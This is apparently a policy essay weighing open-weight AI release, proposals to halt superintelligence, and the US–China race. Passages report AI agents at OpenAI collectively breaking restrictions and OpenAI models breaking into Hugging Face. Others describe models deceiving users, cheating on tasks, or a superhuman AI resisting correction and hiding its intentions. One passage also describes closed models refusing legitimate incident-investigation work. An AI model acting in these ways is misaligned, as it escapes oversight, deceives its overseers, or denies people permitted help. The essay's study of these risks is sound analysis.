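It is less clear that the power reaches ordinary people. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a model needs computing power, further training and oversight before it is useful, and that only a few organisations can supply these. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is dozens of times the memory of an ordinary home computer, so most people who use Kimi K3 will rent it from a hosting company. Customers can choose among many hosts, which is much better than depending on one developer, but they still rely on hardware they don't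 own. They also depend on somebody being willing to pay for the next model and give it away.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. In a post about Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because cheap alternatives discourage investment in better models. He argued that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling that future "a dystopian hellscape". On this view, open weights would transfer power from companies to the government.

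In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) answers that "a commodity is not communism". Linux, a free operating system, did many of the same jobs as Windows, and companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Stout also argues that Ball's position is inconsistent, because if the best models are worth paying for, customers will keep paying and free models won't destroy the investment.

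That doesn't quite follow, because a new model could be worth paying for and still fail to earn back its cost if a free one caught up in six months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, accepts this part of Ball's argument in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He expects open models to reduce the leading companies' profits and slow their progress somewhat, and he welcomes this because it gives society more time to adjust.

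The claim that slower investment would lead to state provision is much weaker. Companies that profit when models are free have a reason to fund them, and Nvidia has already invested in two American developers of open models, Reflection AI and Prime Intellect. Ball's employer signed the July letter within about a week of his post.

Ball also predicted that the administration would not ban Chinese models but would have agencies issue informal guidance that made them legally risky to use. Newcomer wondered whether Ball was also hoping for this, and Sacks denounced the idea. But Lambert describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, so reading the post as a call to prohibit them would be a mistake.

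### Many eyes find flaws

Programmers have long argued that open-source software is safer because anyone can inspect it. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The signers of the July letter apply this argument to AI, and Huang adds that a world relying on one model would have a "single source of failure".

Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read trillions of weights this way. Researchers who have the weights can still do many things a closed developer may not allow, such as watching the model's internal activity, retraining it to see what changes, and repeating one another's tests on exactly the same version. But they can't see what the developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. James Landay, a computer scientist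 at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious for this reason, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models.

Repair is a bigger problem than inspection. People who run flawed software are usually the ones at risk, so they want the corrected version. If an AI model's flaw is that it will help someone make a weapon, the person running it may want that help and will keep the old copy. With many people inspecting the model, someone can find such a flaw and usefully warn everyone about it, but they can't remove it from copies held by people who want to exploit it. Judging whether the warning helps defenders more than the flaw helps attackers requires evidence about particular kinds of attack.

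### Users own what they run

An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, as the Action Plan noted, and can adapt the model to its work. It also doesn't lose the model when a supplier raises prices, changes its terms or receives an order from the Commerce Department. It can run the model locally where delays matter, and Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone that can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre. Lambert thought the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could become a turning point for open models, because it showed how much a government could depend on one company's terms. He cites the slogan "not your weights, not your brain" for this idea in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*.

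The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave the argument a practical example. The company first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an attack and carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the investigation with an open-weight model that it ran itself.

The argument that open weights give customers more control is the most solid of the four, because it doesn't depend on predictions about how AI will develop and the benefits are already visible. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that customers gain control. But the argument supports releasing good models more than it supports releasing the very strongest. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building needs a model that reads them reliably, and that model may be well short of superhuman. The same control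 that helps the hospital also lets criminals remove a model's safeguards.

### Others will publish anyway

Huang said that Anthropic should make Mythos available because "open models are available anyhow". Sacks made a similar point in August, saying that restricting open models wouldn't stop China from building "the next Kimi" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China*, 2026). If someone will publish an equivalent model regardless, an American restriction burdens American developers without protecting anyone.

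R Street offers the most concrete evidence. Within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. R Street concludes that Anthropic had limited access to one model, but the ability had already spread. This is a real problem for the view that holding back a single model will contain an ability. It falls somewhat short of showing that the older models match Mythos, though, because looking for flaws in programs where another model has just found some is easier than deciding where to look.

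The argument that releasing a model adds little risk assumes that an equivalent model exists or soon will. This is true for most releases, but not for the first model to reach a dangerous new level of capability, because no one else has a comparable model to publish. A superhuman model would be in that position, at least for a while.

Foreign developers may also stop releasing open-weight models. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in July, but R Street notes signs that Beijing may restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, an American company that released its own could no longer say it was only matching what was already available.

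### Who would release a superhuman model

Few people or companies that defend open release have said what they would do with a superhuman model. Startups whose business is building open models come closest to promising to release one.

Reflection AI, one of the original 25 signers, is the clearest case. It says its mission is to "build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone", so that a few companies don't capture its power. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, the company also promises to assess its models' abilities and risks before release, but it doesn't say what result would make it withhold a model. Prime Intellect, a later signer, raised $130 million to build an "open superintelligence stack", meaning the tools for making such systems, but that doesn't quite commit it to publishing whatever people make with them. Poolside, another later signer, has made open weights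 its default and plans to release "increasingly capable models in the open", as Interconnects reported.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) makes the most direct argument for opening the strongest models. It says that keeping them behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism". Brooks now runs public policy at Black Forest Labs, which signed the letter, but the essay predates the letter and doesn't commit the company to its position.

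Most of the other prominent signers, including Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, defend open models in general without stating a limit. Sacks, Brookings and R Street, who did not sign, make much the same case. R Street acknowledges risks such as tampering and would address them with voluntary guidelines and better tools for checking models. Brookings wants open and closed models to thrive side by side. Neither says what should happen if an open model became better than any human expert at designing a virus.

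Two signers have indicated a limit to their support for open release. Lambert, whose newsletter business signed, thinks publishing Mythos would have done relatively little harm, but that a model "truly alone at the frontier" would pose serious risks if its weights were open. He wants people to use the best models under controlled access for several months before similar open ones appear. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, so OpenAI is very unlikely to favour publishing superhuman weights as soon as they exist.

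The letter is good evidence that the industry opposes restrictions on today's open models, but poor evidence that 235 organisations hold the release position in full. None of the signers discussed here has said it would publish a superhuman model regardless of test results.

### The release that nobody can undo

The main objection to releasing everything predates the current dispute. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an early email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer (quoted in Willison, 2024). He worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

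Permissionless innovation works well when people can repair the damage. If a company sells a faulty product that hurts customers, courts can award compensation and the company can improve the next version. Nobody can withdraw published weights, but society can still recover from most of the harms that current models make possible. A superhuman model might allow harms that society can't recover from, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that act against people and that no one can shut down. Punishing the user, as Andreessen Horowitz proposes, does little good after a pandemic. Waiting for "demonstrated harms", as the letter proposes, could mean acting only after irreversible harm has occurred.

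Amodei made part of this objection in the reply Anthropic published three days after the letter. He denied ever wanting a ban on open weights and called harmless open models "a public good". He worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

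Huang, who supports open release, replies that the catastrophes are imaginary. He may be right, but the objection to open release holds if there is even a modest chance that he is wrong, and his confidence about today's systems doesn't tell us much about superhuman ones. The letter argues that closed models aren't safe either, and the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July are a good example. Still, OpenAI could switch those models off. The damage may be just as permanent if thieves steal a closed model, but that is a reason to guard the weights better rather than to release them.

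Lambert replies more carefully. He thinks open models will eventually reach every important level of ability whether or not they are legal, so the main task is to prepare. He fears that heavy restrictions would lead people to think they no longer needed to. On this view, delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, so his reply is more an argument against relying on restrictions than for immediate release.

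The best reply is that keeping the weights closed is risky too, because concentrated power might also be permanent. Reflection AI warns of a "runaway dynamic that locks everyone else out", in which a handful of companies control the money, computing power and people needed to build AI. If those companies, or a government that took them over, had superhuman AI, they might become impossible to remove from power.

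It is hard to say whether publishing the weights or keeping them closed is the worse gamble. A developer that keeps its weights closed this year can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are out. That favours waiting, unless the people in control have by then become too powerful for anyone to make them share. Publication might also do less to prevent that concentration of power than its supporters hope. If a superhuman model needs a large data centre to run, the first to benefit from the published weights would be other big companies and foreign governments, and individuals would still have to rent access.

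## The case for shutting everything down

Supporters of a halt want to ensure that nobody builds a superhuman model, so that there are no weights for anyone to obtain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made their best-known case for this in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whether the company that built it was careful or reckless, American or Chinese.

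### Why it wouldn't matter who built it

The argument starts from the fact that programmers don't write an AI model's goals into it, and nobody can read its weights well enough to predict how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. A model trained to be useful might end up pursuing a goal that only happened to coincide with usefulness during training, and a superhuman model could pursue that goal against people's wishes. It could kill people without hating them, either because they might build a competing AI or as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

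Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superhuman AI, because a system that can outthink people can also stop them from correcting it, so they couldn't recover from the first serious failure and try again. In their view, a cautious company knows no more than a careless one about how to avoid that failure, so supporters of a halt see little value in an American lead.

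As evidence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick models into answering questions they are trained to refuse, and some models mislead users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. A September 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a newer example. According to the announcement, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and together broke the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

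These cases show that developers do not fully control current models. They are weaker evidence about superhuman models, which might be harder to control or might come with better methods of control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposals is slightly more cautious than the book's title, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

The case for a halt doesn't require even that much confidence. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that many experts put the risk about that high. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These numbers are guesses, since nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of event, but nobody has good grounds for a number close to zero either. A 10 percent risk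 would justify a halt if the halt could work and was less dangerous than continuing.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for another "warning shot", though many people who accept the risk would rather stop later. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once a model has that ability, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which is much harder than controlling training alone.

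### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the most detailed plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would manage the detailed limits. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the control problem.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and sets three levels:

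- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training. This is about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

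To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with smaller clusters could not easily train a banned model. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

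Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's account of it. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does.

Limiting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans designs for better AI chips and methods for training across many small sites.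 Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Governments would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing AI researchers, monitoring where they work, placing auditors in some organisations, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft would allow such attacks on countries that never signed.

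### The 2025 statement and the Sanders–Casar bill

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, who served under Obama and Biden. The statement proposes no computing limits or means of enforcement. The signatures show that people with very different politics support the principle, but not that they would support a treaty like MIRI's.

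Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders had proposed a simpler measure in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety.

The September bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

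The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

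This makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article critical of the bill, points out that hacking is also on the list, so by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw models already in use. That objection is hard to answer without narrowing the list. Supporters of a halt might welcome a ban on current models, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. A court would also have to decide how much help with research counts as automating it.

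People who broke the law, intentionally or recklessly, could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract Republicans.

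### What would happen to open weights

None of the four proposals is mainly about open weights, and their effects on them differ a lot.

| Proposal | Existing open-weight models | New open-weight models | Published algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | People could keep running them | None more powerful than today's | Illegal to publish more efficient or powerful methods |
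| Scher and colleagues' draft | Legal to run, but not to modify heavily | Legal if training stays within the limits | Illegal to publish banned research |
| 2025 statement | No rule | Nobody could build a superhuman model to publish | No rule |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Illegal to possess if they have a precursor trait | The same, plus the pause on the largest models | No rule in the sponsors' summary |

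Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit on chips than the draft does. Nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Scher and colleagues leave existing models legal because no government could collect all the copies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. The draft restricts only their further training, to 10²³ operations. It has no rule against publishing new weights as such, so a university could train a small model and put it online. But DeepSeek couldn't train another R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a company couldn't publish a new training method alongside its weights if the method counted as banned research.

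The Sanders–Casar bill is more lenient about model size but stricter about possession. Its pause wouldn't cover a model like R1, which was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the bill forbids anyone to "possess" a system with a precursor trait, so anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model that was good enough at hacking would apparently be breaking the law. The sponsors' early summary also counted AI that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities. That would matter particularly for open-weight models, because their developers couldn't rely on safety training that users can remove.

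Even the more permissive draft is hard to combine with open release. A halt depends on watching a limited number of large sites, but people can improve a published model elsewhere. The draft limits each training run separately, so people could make many small improvements, each building on the last, and share the results. They could also find better ways to prompt a model, which involves no training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable.

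Many people could run a strong model without inspectors knowing. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, could hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3 and would still be within the draft's limit for unmonitored chips.

That may be acceptable if the published models are far from dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI couldn't do enough research to substantially speed up the creation of superhuman AI. This is much less true now, when AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. If an open-weight model can do such work, enforcing a halt would require controlling what people run on their own machines, and the halt might fail even then. Each release of a stronger open-weight model before a treaty therefore makes the treaty harder to enforce.

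Supporters of open release and supporters of a halt both fear that a few people will control superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control the first superhuman system, and they propose a treaty to keep anyone from having one. But the treaty would give two governments a veto over advanced computing worldwide, and Scher and colleagues admit that states could abuse its monitoring of chips and researchers.

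### Would China comply?

The objection that China would carry on is very strong if only the United States halts. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The Sanders–Casar bill would start the domestic pause immediately and have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to pausing at home before those agreements are reached. President Trump said that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

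Stopping would also mean losing AI's benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington (ITIF, 2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" that would give up both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A country that stopped alone would lose these benefits without removing the danger.

Advocates of a shutdown reply that China would have the same reason to stop as America. A country that cheats in an ordinary arms race can gain an advantage, but if nobody can control superhuman AI, the cheater dies too. David Abecassis, one of the draft's contributors, compares the proposed coalition to military alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union formed such an alliance in the Second World War.

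That reply is logical but depends on both governments believing the premise. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, whereas the danger from superhuman AI is a prediction that many experts dispute. A Chinese or American leader who thought that engineers could control such AI would have the usual reasons to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and their plan begins with smaller steps, such as hotlines and shared information about risks.

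Past treaties give only limited reassurance that a shutdown would hold. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. A nuclear treaty can succeed despite four failures, but by MIRI's reasoning even one would be too many for superhuman AI.

China's unwillingness in 2025 doesn't prove that it would refuse a serious American offer. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The objection is a stronger argument against the United States stopping alone than against negotiating.

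### Could anyone check?

Large training runs are easier to detect than most secret projects because they need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a building. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. China's own chip industry makes detection harder, but large sites can still be found.

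Smaller sites are the main problem. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and a cluster of 100 could reach it in four months. A single violation might not be a disaster, because they set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, but that margin shrinks as training methods improve.

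Research is even harder to monitor. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and governments could keep track of many of them. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

Another weakness in the draft's inspection rules is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, so China and America could each veto inspections of their own sites. Each country could still use its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But a country that was refused would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and attacking another nuclear power.

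Verification therefore looks feasible for the largest projects but unreliable for small ones. It could slow progress considerably, but it could not guarantee that nobody ever builds superhuman AI. Verification has probably become harder since November 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. A year later, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

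### Most safety organisations have stayed neutral

Most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open-weight AI, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten, although some of its defenders suspect that people worried about extinction are behind efforts to restrict it. He knows of no safety organisation that makes the issue central to its activism. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight AI, he says, but they present this as an unwanted side effect.

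The proposals mostly support him. The 2025 statement doesn't mention open weights, and the MIRI draft discusses weights already released mainly to explain why governments can't recall them. MIRI's list of steps governments could take immediately includes working with China on standards for open weights that might help people make weapons, but not a general ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, didn't endorse the Sanders–Casar bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

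There are exceptions to this neutrality. In September 2023 the activist Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against the "irreversible proliferation" of its models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, that many open-model developers considered a threat. Most of these groups don't campaign for or against open release, but their policies could still restrict it.

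Alexander's own reasons are partly tactical. He thinks governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning. Superhuman AI might be one, because it might hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals using open weights would probably cause smaller disasters first, and governments would then act. He accepts that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the first one might be very large. A ban after that attack couldn't recall the model the attacker used.

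## The case for beating China above all

Supporters of the beat-China position think that people probably can control superhuman AI, and that whoever does so first could overpower everyone else. They therefore think that which country builds it first matters more than anything else about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't matter which country did, because nobody could control it.

### Why a short lead could be decisive

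Aschenbrenner makes the argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

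Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman AI could produce a lead like that much faster. Billions of copies would work day and night as scientists and engineers, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. A country one to three years ahead in AI could then have as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks this could defeat even nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI also took over AI research and sped it up, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

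In 2024 he thought China could still win. It could make AI chips that were only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could steal the training methods it lacked. He feared that a Chinese government with superhuman AI could rule through robot police and soldiers that would never mutiny, so no coup or uprising could remove it.

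This argument is weakest where it moves from having the best model to having the best army. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should count for so little. The Gulf War partly supports that doubt, because the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building, and that superhuman hacking might cripple an army without any new factories. Nobody knows whether hacking could do that to a nuclear power.

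Even a modest chance of permanent defeat would make an American lead very valuable. But supporters of a halt reason the same way about a modest chance of extinction, so this argument can't show that the lead matters more than the danger of losing control of AI.

The beat-China position also has support close to the administration. In May 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published Yusuf Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Mahmood wants the government to follow AI's progress closely, keep America ahead in building and using it, deny it to adversaries, and prepare for attacks that AI makes possible. Denying it to adversaries would include tighter export controls, better protection against theft, and tools to "potentially disable foreign projects" that develop dangerous abilities.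 He rejects "doomerism" but accepts that the dangers are real, and he expects AI to make new biological weapons easier to create.

### Weights as military secrets

If a few months could decide the contest, publishing the best American weights would give up the lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the secrets of AGI deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine. He is writing about theft, but the argument applies even more strongly to publication, which would let China obtain the weights without having to steal them.

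Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement and concluded that it wouldn't. The Germans had no published result to check this against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, but the example shows how a published result can save a rival years of work.

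In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good. He considered it more urgent to protect the methods for developing models, because China could use them in every later training run. He estimated that they could help China as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He expected the weights to become critical once a model could do an AI researcher's job. His greatest worry was that China would then steal them and run many copies of the model to improve its own AI, eliminating the American lead.

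That point may now be close, since AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. So Aschenbrenner's argument gives much more reason to keep the strongest weights closed than it did when he made it.

Some people in Washington apply the argument to open release. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the Chinese military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said a bill called the ENFORCE Act was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open weights.

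Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, wants a threshold above which nobody may publish weights. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk to AI researchers and officials, he said open release conflicts with export controls on chips. The United States refuses to sell China the chips it needs to train a strong model, while American companies give away models they have already trained.

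One common objection to secrecy is that security measures slow American companies down. Aschenbrenner replies that it is better to work at 90 percent of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed and have China get everything. He is right if the companies can keep the results. He quotes Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm is now a leading defender of open weights. Andreessen assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to improve security, but someone who thought security was hopeless could take it as a reason to publish, because secrecy would then keep the research only from Americans and their allies.

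Keeping model weights closed may also hinder China less than it hinders weaker enemies. According to an article on software export bans in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller states and armed groups may depend more on open ones. The strongest American weights would still help China if they were well ahead of its own. Withholding most other releases would hinder a terrorist group more than it would hinder the Chinese army.

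Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead, but open weights are not his main concern. In Anthropic's July reply to the open-weights letter, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He would rather limit the chips China can use for training. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chip controls don't restrict what Americans publish, so they are compatible with either release policy. They would also reduce Nvidia's sales, but would not affect Anthropic's own business.

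### American models everywhere

Others who want to beat China think the US should keep releasing open weights. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. They will download an open model, adapt it to their language and laws, and build public services and products on it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the country whose models they choose will earn the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and technical standards. If Washington restricts American open weights, these users will build on Chinese models instead.

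CNAS made a similar case in 2024, and several signers and supporters of the July letter make it now. Microsoft's copy of the letter says American leadership in AI will be judged "not by one frontier AI model". Brookings says the greatest single potential threat to that leadership is policies that impede American open-weight development. The hope in the Action Plan that American open models would become global standards rests on the same idea.

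Both groups believe AI will largely determine which country leads the world. Supporters of secrecy think the advantage comes from having the strongest model first, while supporters of diffusion, which means getting American models into use everywhere, think it comes from having the most people build on your technology. Influence from diffusion takes years to grow, and a country with decisive military power could override it. If superhuman AI brings such power within months, a large share of the world's model downloads won't protect America. But if AI's effects come more slowly, keeping American weights closed could give up a large market and a lot of influence without gaining the expected military advantage.

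Diffusion also gives America weaker influence than supporters of diffusion sometimes suggest. An American company can cut off a foreign customer of its closed model, but it can't cut off an Indonesian ministry that has downloaded the weights of an open one. The ministry may still prefer American tools and engineers because it knows them, and it may be less exposed to flaws that a Chinese developer hid in a model. These are real benefits, but they give Washington little leverage in a crisis.

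### Closed at the frontier, open behind it

Keeping the strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones is compatible with both views. OpenAI already does roughly this, selling access to its best models and releasing gpt-oss with open weights. The US government could allow American developers to publish any model no stronger than the best Chinese open model. China would gain little from weights no better than its own, and everyone else would have an American alternative. Developers could still keep their most valuable training methods private.

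This works best when the gap between the two levels is wide. If Chinese developers publish models only months behind the American frontier, American open models must be about as close to the frontier to compete. Mahmood puts the average lag at three months. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best work, as its draft export controls led some people to expect, American developers could leave a wider gap.

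The compromise gets harder to defend as AI approaches superhuman ability. Publishing a model a few months behind the frontier is safe only if a lead of that length matters less than Aschenbrenner thinks. Once the best closed model can automate AI research, the next-best model may be able to do much of that work too, and publishing it would give China most of what secrecy was meant to protect. Anyone who holds both views therefore has to say at what level of ability publication should stop. Beall wants a cutoff but didn't specify one in his talk.

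Mahmood doesn't really settle the matter. His plan for denying AI to adversaries covers chips, cloud computing and theft, but he also writes that neither developers nor the government can limit the spread of open-weight systems. That is true of already published weights and largely true of future Chinese models, but not of an American model that is still on its developer's servers.

### A race leaves less time for safety

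A country trying to win has a reason to skip tests and ignore warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argue for slowing down so that society has more time to prepare and solve the safety problems. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want superintelligence to take many years to develop, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

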